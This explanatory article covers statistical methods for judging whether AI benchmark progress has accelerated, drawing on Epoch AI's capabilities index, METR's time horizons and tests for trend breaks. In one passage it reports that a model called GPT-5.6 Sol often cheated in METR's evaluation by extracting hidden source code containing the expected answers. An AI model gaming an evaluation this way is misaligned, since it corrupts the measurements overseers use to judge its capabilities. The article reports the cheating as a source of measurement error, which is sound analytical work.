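# Estimating changes in the pace of AI benchmark progress as they happen

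## What does it mean for the trend in AI progress to shift?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and outside testers run each new AI model on many benchmarks, and researchers often summarize the results by fitting a straight line to the scores of successive models. The slope of that line is a common measure of the pace of AI progress. Depending on the scale, researchers express it in index points per year or as a doubling time in months. The trend has shifted when the slope changes and stays changed, so that forecasts based on the old line have growing errors.

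People want to know about such a shift while it is happening. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published an estimate for the developer Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, they improve as much in one year as they previously did in nearly two.

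### Why one benchmark makes a poor long series

Following one benchmark for many years doesn't reliably measure the pace of progress, because every score has a floor and a ceiling. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, describes three regimes. A model far too weak for the benchmark scores at the floor, which is 0% on most tests and 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. A model whose ability roughly matches the difficulty gets a middling score, which rises in step with ability. A model far too strong for the benchmark scores close to 100%.

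A benchmark cannot reliably distinguish between two models that both score near 0% or both score near 100%, even if one is much more capable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. The later models o1 and o3 would both score near 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so each one can track progress only for a short time.

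Even when ability improves steadily, the score on a single benchmark can also seem to speed up and then slow down, because it rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. Test designers can widen the useful range by mixing easy and hard questions, but *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that this makes the result noisier across the whole range. In its example, a test has 1,000 questions spread over many levels of difficulty, so few of them sit at any one level.

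### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI gets round the problem by chaining benchmarks together. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model, estimated from results on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. The method comes from item response theory, a statistical model that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together on one scale. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had sat different exams. In the ECI, AI models take the place of the students and whole benchmarks take the place of the questions:

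score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, which is the same number on every benchmark, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The factor α is the benchmark's steepness, meaning how sharply scores rise around the point where C equals D. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the model should score 50%.

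Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 index points, but differ in steepness, or how quickly scores rise with model ability. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a steepness of 0.08, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI has a steepness of 0.21. A model at 140 points should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. The steeper test separates models of similar ability well, but it soon stops being useful for comparing stronger models.

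Old and new models can be placed on one scale because some models have scores on more than one benchmark. Suppose an old model and a middling one both have scores on an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new model both have scores on a hard benchmark. The middling model's two scores indicate how much harder the second benchmark is, which makes the old and new models comparable even though they share no benchmark. The fitting procedure does this for all models and benchmarks at once by searching for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the observed scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

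The formula does not fix the scale's zero point or unit. Adding ten points to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so a pace of 14 points a year means only that each year's progress equals 70% of the gap between those two models. Standard item response theory uses results on single questions, but these are often unavailable, so the index uses the average score on each whole benchmark. As Ho and colleagues acknowledge, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore give it roughly double weight.

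Analysts draw the trend line through the frontier series, which includes only models that scored higher on release than every earlier model. Most models are therefore excluded. Claude Fable 5 entered the series in June 2026 with 162.5 points, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not, because it scored 161.1 when it came out a month later. In data that Epoch AI took from the index on 1 September 2026, the frontier rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering, which first appeared in September 2024) and by 6 points a year for models without that training.

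### The time horizon

METR's series has a more tangible unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's time horizon as the human working time of tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. They paid skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and timed the successful attempts. The tasks range from one second to 30 hours of human time. Picking a shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds, for example, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. AI models then attempted the same tasks about eight times each. Success becomes rarer as the human time grows, and for each model the researchers fitted a curve to that decline:

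probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the probability is one half.

The formula has the same form as the ECI's, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' own scores, whereas METR uses measured completion times or, where no good timing exists, an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes METR's method as item response theory tied to an outside scale. This scale gives METR's results a unit that a layperson can understand. The ECI lacks such a unit but in return can include almost any benchmark.

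A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, though many people think it means that the model works alone for that long. AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The series also has a ceiling. METR marked values above 16 hours as unreliable with the 228 tasks it was then using, and in November 2026 it released an update with tasks estimated to take people far longer, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

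METR plots horizons on a logarithmic axis. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. On an ordinary axis, the early models would lie flat along the bottom and the curve would seem to have just taken off, no matter when one looked. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so growth by a constant factor makes a straight line and a bend means a change of pace. METR found that an exponential curve fit the models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. The method does not force this result, because release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian stress. Epoch AI also leaves release dates out of its estimates of the ECI.

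The slope of the trend line gives the doubling time. If the natural logarithm of the horizon rises by b a year, the horizon grows by a factor of e^b a year and doubles every 0.693/b years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. METR estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023. A year contains 365/131 = 2.79 doublings, and 2^2.79 is 6.9, so the horizon grows about sevenfold a year. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, corresponds to a wide range of annual growth, from more than tenfold down to just under fivefold.

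A trend's slope is inversely proportional to its doubling time. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, the slope ratio (the later slope divided by the earlier one) is 7/4, or 1.75. Progress is then 75% faster, although the doubling time is only 43% shorter.

### Four explanations for the same bend

On either scale, steady progress appears as a straight line. If the newest models land above it, the cause could be measurement noise, which is the difference between a published score and the value the same measure would give without error. In that case the pace has not changed, and later models should scatter around the old line. The gain could also be a level jump, a real improvement that happens only once. Progress then continues at the old slope, along a line parallel to the old one and a fixed distance above it. In a trend break, the slope changes at some date and stays changed,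 so the gap to the old line widens every month. Under smooth acceleration, the slope has been rising gradually all along, and no particular date marks the change.

These are hard to tell apart, as an invented series shows. A frontier model comes out every three months, and each score may be off by three points either way, about the width of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the leading models of 2026. The first five models score 100, 102, 104, 106 and 108, a pace of 8 points a year. The next two score 112 and 115, while the old pace would have given 110 and 112.

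| Explanation | Values for the last two models (scores: 112 and 115) | Slope at the end, points a year | Forecast 3 months on | Forecast 12 months on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise around the old line | 110.0 and 112.0 | 8 | 114.0 | 120.0 |
| Jump of 2.5 points after the fifth model | 112.5 and 114.5 | 8 | 116.5 | 122.5 |
| Break at the fifth model | 111.6 and 115.2 | 14.4 | 118.8 | 129.6 |
| Smooth acceleration (a quadratic curve through all seven) | 111.6 and 115.0 | 14.1, still rising | 118.7 | 132.0 |

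All four accounts come within three points of both scores, so two scores are not enough to decide between them. But the current pace is 8 points a year on two of the accounts and about 14 on the other two. Noise fits worst, because it requires two errors in the same direction. However, the other three each have at least one extra number to adjust, such as the size of the jump or the new slope, and extra numbers always bring a curve closer to the data. The next model will not settle much either, because the forecasts for it differ by less than five points. After a year, the forecasts for a break and a smooth acceleration are at least seven points above the other two, and an observer could say with some confidence that the pace had changed. Whether it changed suddenly or gradually would still be unclear, because those two forecasts differ by only 2.4 points.

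Real series are harder to interpret because the explanations can combine. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and two indices of its own. These included a single straight line, a line with one break, several smoothly accelerating curves, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which amount to a jump combined with a steeper slope. The separate lines predicted best on three of the four measures, but several accelerating curves also did well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

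The same ambiguity came up in 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that, based on publicly released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks that argument fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are added to the chart.

### Why the end of a series is the hard part

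A filtered estimate of how fast a series was rising on a given date uses only the data up to that date, while a smoothed estimate also uses later data. In the invented series, the filtered estimate of the slope at the seventh model could reasonably be anything from 8 to 14 points a year. If the next four models score 119, 122, 126 and 130, the smoothed estimate would be close to 14. If they score 116, 119, 120 and 123, it would be close to 8, and what looked like a bend was most likely a one-time jump.

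Any estimate of the current slope depends heavily on the latest score, but an outlier is harder to spot there than in the middle of the series because there are no later scores to compare it with. ECI scores for the strongest models are also uncertain because the most informative results for these models come from the newest benchmarks. Few models have done well on those benchmarks yet, so their difficulty is hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues suspect that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are somewhat too high.

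Ho and colleagues also give a real example of a filtered estimate going wrong. They drew a line through the frontier as it stood at the start of September 2024 and extended it for a year. The actual models came out slightly above the line, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Ho and colleagues chose the date knowing it was the worst possible one for a forecast, which a forecaster at the time did not know.

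In METR's first paper, published in 2025, Kwa and colleagues wrote that the trend may have accelerated since 2024. A version revised after o3's release in April 2025 adds that o3 was above the long-run trend. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* calls the original hint of acceleration pretty speculative because it rested on six data points, and treats METR's January 2026 estimates as confirmation.

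Researchers can simulate a filtered estimate in hindsight by using only the scores up to a given date. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured how far the curve's predictions missed the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is a fairer test than asking which curve best fits the complete record, but it is still easier than forecasting in real time because it used scores as they stood in 2026. A forecaster in 2024 would have had that day's vintage, meaning the data before later revisions, and each refit of the ECI can change the scores of old models as well as new ones.

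## How noisy is each point, and how much does that blur the slope?

The slope at the end of a series depends on a few recent scores, each with its own error. Testers can reduce some of this error by adding questions or repeating runs. The rest comes from choices about what to test and how to score it. In 2026, one such choice changed a single model's result by more than a year's worth of progress.

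### Sampling error in a single score

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of the questions its designers could have written, and another sample would have given the same model a slightly different score. Statisticians measure this variation with the standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and the one that an endless supply of similar questions would produce. When a model answers a share p of N unrelated questions correctly,

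standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

A model that scores 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 percentage points. About 95% of scores are within two standard errors of the true value, so the same model could easily score 43% on one version of the test and 56% on another. With 1,000 questions the standard error falls to 1.6 points, and halving it again would take four times as many questions.

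The formula understates the standard error when questions resemble each other. If three questions depend on the same trick, a model will tend to get all three right or all three wrong, so they provide little more information than one question would. For groups of m questions whose results correlate by ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). METR's suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, or roughly three per family. If results within a family correlated by 0.5, the standard error would be 1.4 times what the simple formula gives, and the 230 tasks would give only as much information as 115 unrelated ones. METR's families range from one task to 20, and METR gives the tasks in large families less weight, so a family of 16 counts as much as four single tasks.

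### Repeated runs and the choice of tasks

A language model's output is partly random, so it may complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next. METR now runs six attempts at each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

We can use those proportions to estimate how much repeated attempts help. Suppose GPT-5 has a 50% chance of succeeding at each task in the mixed group. With one attempt per task, a third of the variance then comes from chance differences between attempts at the same task, and two thirds from which tasks happen to be in the suite. Making six attempts instead of one cuts the standard error by 15%. An unlimited number would cut it by only 18%, because repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce the variance from task selection.

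In a review of its own modelling, METR (2026) also found that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. METR estimates the size of this uncertainty with the bootstrap. It draws families at random from the suite, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, so some items come up twice and others not at all. It calculates the horizon from this altered suite and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval that METR publishes. This interval often extends a factor of two in each direction, so an estimated horizon of four hours could be as short as two or as long as eight.

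A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks whose details are public, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. The difference came almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks in a public set called RE-Bench. On one of them, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine. Even so, they would affect the horizon less in a suite with fewer tasks of that kind.

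### Uncertain human times

The time horizon also contains error from METR's estimates of how long each task takes a person. If a task listed at six hours really takes two, a model that completes it gets too much credit. In its review, METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates it uses for untimed tasks are within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could therefore take anywhere from two to 32.

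METR's published intervals leave out the error in the tasks' listed times. Adding more tasks would not remove this error, because it biases the top of the scale upward. The tasks with the longest listed times will include many whose times are overestimates, just as the top scorers in an exam will include many who had a lucky day. The strongest models' horizons are therefore probably too high.

METR estimated the size of this effect by adding extra random errors to the task times, recording how the horizons responded, and extrapolating back to a suite with no errors. It estimated that correcting the errors would lower the newest models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything between zero and 60%. In a cruder check, METR capped the listed times at eight hours, which lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

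### Why the newest scores are the least certain

Near the top of a test, a score can have a small standard error and still give an imprecise estimate of the model's ability. On a 100-question test as steep as ARC-AGI (α = 0.21 in the ECI's formula), a model that scores 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which corresponds to about one point on the index. A model that scores 98% has a standard error of only 1.4 percentage points, but this corresponds to 3.4 index points because the curve is much flatter there.

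Epoch AI's intervals also widen as models get stronger. The 90% interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, 3.4 for GPT-5.2, 3.7 for GPT-5.4, 5.0 for GPT-5.5 and 5.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the widening probably comes from fixing GPT-5 at exactly 150, since any error in the size of an index point has a larger effect on scores further from 150.

METR's series shows the problem more starkly. The first two estimates below come from its earlier, smaller suite.

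| Model | Estimated horizon | Interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 6.5 |

METR published the first of these in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. One of the main researchers behind the time horizon wrote in a post for METR that he had no idea whether the true value for the second was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the figure for Opus 4.6 literally. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she explains that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human completion times for the very long tasks are more often guesses.

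The shortage of long tasks was acute for Mythos Preview, because only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. An estimate so close to the length of the suite's longest tasks depends heavily on the shape of the curve that METR fits, so the model's narrower interval probably doesn't mean that the measurement is better.

METR's review shows how much the choice of curve affects the estimated horizon for Opus 4.6. The model occasionally failed tasks that take people only a few minutes. A logistic curve can fit such failures only by sloping gently, and a gentle slope reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR counted every result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change made the model's record strictly better. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

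With GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended mainly on a scoring rule. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In its evaluation of the model, METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

- 11.3 hours if every attempt with cheating counts as a failure, which is METR's usual rule (95% interval 5 to 40 hours)
- 71 hours if those attempts are left out (13 to 11,400 hours)
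- over 270 hours if they count as successes

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, and at a doubling time of 131 days, growth by that factor would take about 20 months. The interval around the first figure does not include this spread, because the bootstrap applies the same scoring rule in every draw.

METR based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend. This is reasonable in a safety assessment, but because the conclusion relies on the trend, it can't also be used as evidence that the trend has held.

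### From noisy points to a noisy slope

Let σ be the standard error of each score. If n models come out at even intervals over T years, and their errors are independent and equally large, the line of best fit through their scores has a slope with this standard error:

standard error of the slope = σ / √(T²n(n + 1)/(12(n − 1)))

Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the ECI's leading models of 2026 are about six points wide. A 90% interval spans 3.3 standard errors, so σ, the standard error of each score, is about 1.8 points. At that noise level, the standard error of the slope is 4.6 points a year with five releases in six months, and 1.9 with nine releases in a year.

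The actual frontier series closely matches these two cases. Five models set records between 11 December 2025 and 9 June 2026, and a line through their scores rises by 16.7 points a year. The slope error is about 4.7 because the releases were not quite evenly spaced, which gives a 95% range of 7 to 26. The six months of data are therefore compatible with anything from half the usual pace of 14 points a year to nearly double it. Going back to June 2025 gives nine models, a slope of 15.8 and a range of 12 to 20.

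Lengthening the period reduces the error in the slope much more than adding models does. Nine releases within six months would still leave an error of 3.7 points a year, while five releases spread over a year would reduce it to 2.3. The first and last scores affect the slope most. In the six-month example with five releases, a one-point error in the newest score changes the slope by 1.6 points a year, but the same error in the middle score doesn't change it.

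The formula is easiest to apply to the time horizon when we count in doublings. A 95% interval spans 3.9 standard errors. An interval that extends a factor of two in each direction is two doublings wide, so σ is about 0.5 doublings.

| Series | σ | Slope error, 5 releases in 6 months | Slope error, 9 releases in a year | Trend, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, in points | 1.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 14 |
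| Time horizon, in doublings, with intervals of a factor of two each way | 0.51 | 1.3 | 0.53 | 2.8 |
| Time horizon, in doublings, with intervals as wide as that of Opus 4.6 | 0.93 | 2.3 | 0.96 | 2.8 |

The horizon is the noisier of the two relative to its trend, and with intervals as wide as Opus 4.6's, half a year of data is almost useless for estimating the current slope. Over long periods the same noise hardly matters. Fifteen models spread over six years, each with σ of 0.51, would give a slope error of 0.07 doublings a year, which is about 4% of the slope if the horizon doubles every seven months. This is why METR can be confident about the long-run pace even though individual horizons are so uncertain.

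The estimate for Opus 4.6 shows how easily noise can be mistaken for acceleration. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Lee notes that the model's estimated horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier, and that this helped make progress seem faster. At a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon should have grown by 0.4 doublings in those eight weeks, but the estimate grew by one. The extra 0.6 doublings are smaller than the standard error of the Opus 4.6 estimate alone. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could have been real or a statistical artefact.

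Showing that a slope has changed is harder still, because the estimates of both slopes have errors. Suppose the ECI's true pace rises from 14 to 21 points a year, and an analyst compares the six months before the change with the six months after, with five releases in each. The difference between the two slopes has a standard error of 6.4 points a year, nearly as large as the 7-point rise. With a year and nine releases on each side, the standard error falls to 2.6, and the rise would be fairly clear.

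### Errors that models share

The formula assumes that the models' errors are independent. But all models in a series are tested on many of the same tasks, so they share some errors. The effect on the slope depends on which models share them.

An error that moves every model equally has no effect on the slope. For example, METR averages people's task times with the geometric mean, and the ordinary mean would make them about 25% longer. If that lengthened all tasks by the same factor, every horizon would rise by 25%, which would shift the whole line up on the logarithmic axis and leave the doubling time unchanged. Errors that models only partly share still blur the slope, but less than independent errors do. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.5, the slope error for five ECI releases in six months would fall from 4.6 to 3.2 points a year.

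The real ECI scores are consistent with some of the error being shared across models. The scores of the nine record-setting models from June 2025 to June 2026 typically fall about one point from the trend line fitted to them, although their published intervals imply errors of about 1.5 points. Shared errors would explain the smaller scatter, but so would the selection of record-setters, which removes low scores from the series. Nine models are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

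METR's published intervals don't show how much error cancels when two models are compared, because METR calculates each model's interval separately. If both models attempted the same tasks, it may still be clear which is stronger even when their intervals overlap. A METR researcher expects comparisons between models to be only a bit more precise than the separate intervals suggest, and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

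Errors that affect only the strongest models do not cancel, so they change the slope. The clearest case is overestimated times for long tasks, which barely affect weaker models because those models fail the tasks anyway. If METR's 30% correction is right for the newest model and a model from a year earlier needs none, the true growth over that year was about 2.3 doublings, not the published 2.8. Over the suite's whole range of task lengths (a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13 doublings), the same error would be only about 4%. METR's Tom Cunningham raised this concern about the 2025 acceleration, because most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts.

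More releases would not fix this kind of error. If the horizons of ten new models all depend on the same five long tasks, and those tasks happen to suit AI unusually well, all ten horizons will be too high. The formula would treat them as ten independent measurements and give a small slope error. Fixing this requires longer tasks with reliable times. The November 2026 update supplies only part of that, because the times for its longer tasks are again estimates, according to Newsroom America.

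A sounder method is to redraw the test data once for all models, recalculate every score, fit a new line, and repeat. Epoch AI does this with 500 redrawn versions of the ECI and takes the middle 90% of the slopes as its interval. Errors shared between models then cancel or tilt the line as they would in reality. The formula also treats the newest scores as no noisier than the older ones and assumes that without measurement error every model would lie exactly on the line. Some models are in fact better than the trend and some are worse, so Epoch AI adds this scatter when it predicts where the next record-setting model will land. For a release on 9 June 2026, its 90% range ran from 158.9 to 166.9 points, a width of about seven months of progress.

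## How is a trend break tested, and did one occur in 2024?

The ECI and METR's time horizon both bend upward in 2024. Using scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the ECI frontier rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterward. Noise alone can also produce a bend, so statisticians check whether two lines fit the scores much better than one. The check is simple if they know the date of the suspected break in advance. Nobody knew it for 2024, so analysts picked the date at which the scores bend most, which makes a break look more certain than it is.

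### One line or two

The analyst first fits a single line to all the scores, squares each score's distance from the line and adds up the squares. This total is the residual sum of squares, RSS₁. The analyst then splits the series at a break date, fits a line to each part and calculates the same total, RSS₂. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so some improvement is certain even without a break. The F-statistic compares the improvement with the scatter that remains:

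F = ((RSS₁ − RSS₂)/q) / (RSS₂/(n − k))

Here n is the number of models, k is the number of parameters in the two-line fit, and q is how many more parameters it has than a single-line fit. If there is no break and the analyst chose the break date beforehand, F is usually close to 1. This is called the Chow test, after the economist Gregory Chow.

If the two lines must meet at the break date, only the slope can change, and q is 1. If they don't have to meet, the level can also jump, and q is 2. A high F in the second case may therefore come from a jump alone, with no change in the pace of progress.

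The test estimates noise from the scatter around the lines and does not use the published error of each score, so it can mislead in a short series. In an invented series of seven scores (100, 102, 104, 106, 108, 112 and 115), a break at the fifth model gives an F of 72, where anything above 7.7 is significant. F is this high because the scores happen to lie very close to the two lines, which makes the test underestimate the noise. But each score could be off by three points, and an unbroken line passes within three points of all of them.

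Many analysts use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead:

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second adds a penalty for each estimated parameter. The fit with the lower BIC is preferred. With 17 models, the penalty is ln 17, or about 2.8, per parameter. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), a similar measure, adds 2 per parameter however many models there are.

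### Why searching for the date makes breaks too easy to find

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in 5% of series that have no break. An analyst who runs five unrelated tests and reports the best one has a 23% chance of a false alarm. Trying many break dates also raises the false alarm rate, but 5,000 candidate dates amount to far fewer than 5,000 separate tests because neighbouring dates give nearly the same F. For two joined lines in a long, evenly spaced series, searching the middle 80% of the period raises the rate to roughly 23%, the same as five unrelated tests.

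The remedy is to compare the largest F with what a search would typically find when there is no break. The econometrician Donald Andrews published thresholds for this in 1993. When two parameters may change at the break, the ordinary 5% threshold in a long series is 3.0. Andrews's threshold is about 5.9 if the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the data. In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to series with several breaks. Their procedure tests one break against none, then two against one, and so on, with a higher threshold at each step.

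Both sets of thresholds assume a long series, and the standard tables also assume that the explanatory variable has no trend of its own. Capability series have perhaps 17 points, and the explanatory variable is the date. A bootstrap avoids both assumptions:

1. Fit one line to the real scores and keep the residuals, which are the scores' distances from the line.
2. Build an artificial series by adding randomly drawn residuals to that line, so that it has no break.
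3. Search this series for the best break date, exactly as in the real data, and record the largest F.
4. Repeat thousands of times.

The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F is at least as high as that of the real series. The p-value accounts for the full search because every artificial series goes through it too.

### A worked example from TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, ran this bootstrap on their own benchmark, which uses eight AI research tasks to measure how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results. Their main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needs. A model with a multiplier of 2 reaches the score with half the computing time the expert needs.

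One analysis fitted lines to the logarithm of the multiplier for 17 frontier models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5. It tested every release date with at least three models on each side as a possible break. The F-statistic, which measures how much better two lines fit than one, peaked at 26.5 on 11 December 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the artificial series used for comparison peaked that high. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before that date and has doubled every 3.0 months since.

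The same runs gave a second measure, the performance multiplier, which compares the final scores of model and expert and ignores computing time. F peaked on the same date, but at only 7.2. An ordinary F table for 17 models gives a p-value of 0.8%, which would indicate a second break, and 7.2 is also above Andrews's threshold. In the bootstrap, however, 12% of the series without a break had a peak at least that high. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore kept a single line for this measure, with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

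The search also widens the uncertainty about the new pace. To measure that uncertainty, Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times and refitted the two lines each time.

| Treatment of the break date | 95% interval for the doubling time after the break | Growth per year at the fast end |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 11 December 2025 | 2.3 to 4.8 months | 37-fold |
| Chosen again in every draw | 1.7 to 5.0 months | 130-fold |

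Fixing the date ignores uncertainty about when the break occurred. The break fell on 11 December in only 48% of the draws, and in another 20% it fell three months later, on the release date of GPT-5.4. A later break leaves fewer models for estimating the new slope, which makes extreme values more likely.

The break itself is fairly robust. When Jaffe and Sherburn dropped the two newest models, 82% of the draws still had a break, and at least 91% did under every other variation. But the result comes from only eight tasks, so it is weak evidence about AI in general. The break also came well over a year after the one analysts see in the ECI.

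### How strong is the evidence for a break in the ECI?

Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to the scores of 17 frontier models released between December 2021 and November 2025. It tried 5,000 possible break dates, leaving out the first and last tenth of the period, and the best fit put the break at 8 April 2024. The line after the break was 1.85 times as steep as the line before it. BIC fell from 50.4 with one line to 47.0 with two, and AIC fell from 48.8 to 43.6 (lower is better for both). Epoch AI translates the difference in BIC into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that the scores are 5.7 times as probable with a break as without one.

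The BIC margin of 3.4 points probably overstates the evidence for a break. Epoch AI's penalty counts the break date as one estimated parameter, but searching for the best date gives the model more freedom to fit the data than one parameter would. Counting one more parameter would shrink the margin to 0.6 points.

Epoch AI gives no p-value, but one can be calculated from its AIC figures. They imply that fitting two lines instead of one lowers the residual sum of squares by 42%, which makes F about 10. If the break date had been fixed in advance, the p-value would be about 0.7%. Allowing for the search for the best break date raises it to roughly 4%, assuming evenly spaced models with independent errors. By itself, the ECI data up to 2025 gives moderate evidence of a break.

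Epoch AI also redrew its data 2,000 times, and two lines had the lower BIC in about 80% of the draws. Unlike the four-step bootstrap above, this one draws from the real scores, so the redrawn data contain the bend whether it is genuine or not. The 80% is evidence that the result doesn't depend on one or two models, but it isn't the probability that the break is real. The size and date of the change are also very uncertain. The 90% interval for the slope ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

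Much of this uncertainty comes from the years before the break. Only six of the 17 models came out before April 2024, and four of those date from the winter of 2021–22. The oldest, DeepMind's Gopher, has a score of 104 with a 90% interval from 82 to 110. Epoch AI advises caution about scores from before 2023, though it says leaving them out does not substantially change its conclusions.

Models released since Epoch AI's analysis strengthen the case for a break in 2024. Gemini 3 Pro, the last record-setter in that analysis, scores 153.1 in the September 2026 version of the index. Extrapolating from that score to 9 June 2026 gives 161.7 at the faster pace of 15.5 points a year and 157.7 at the old pace of 8.3. Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5. The search for a break date can't have influenced this comparison, because the analysis was done before the model's release. By then the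 faster pace had lasted more than two years, which is hard to explain as noise.

### What the choice of start date does to METR's figure

METR expresses the change in its series as doubling times. In January 2026, it put the doubling time at 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024.

These periods overlap, since the line since 2019 includes every model in the other two, so the figures don't compare separate periods before and after a break. If the pace rose in 2024, the figure since 2019 averages the slow years with the fast ones and is too long for both the present and the recent past. It also changes as new models come out. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, which uses METR's results up to April 2026, shows about 188 days for the whole series and about 129 since 2023.

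Starting later removes the slow years but leaves fewer models, and it makes the result sensitive to what happened around the start. On METR's first set of tasks, the longest horizon rose only from 5.4 to 8.6 minutes between March and November 2023. It then stayed there until June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than doubled it. A line from early 2023 includes this flat stretch, and a line from mid-2024 does not. Epoch AI lists the horizons from that set up to November 2025, and fitting lines to the record-setters from different start dates gives these doubling times:

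| First model on the line | Models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 13 | 173 days |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 12 | 152 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 11 | 140 days |
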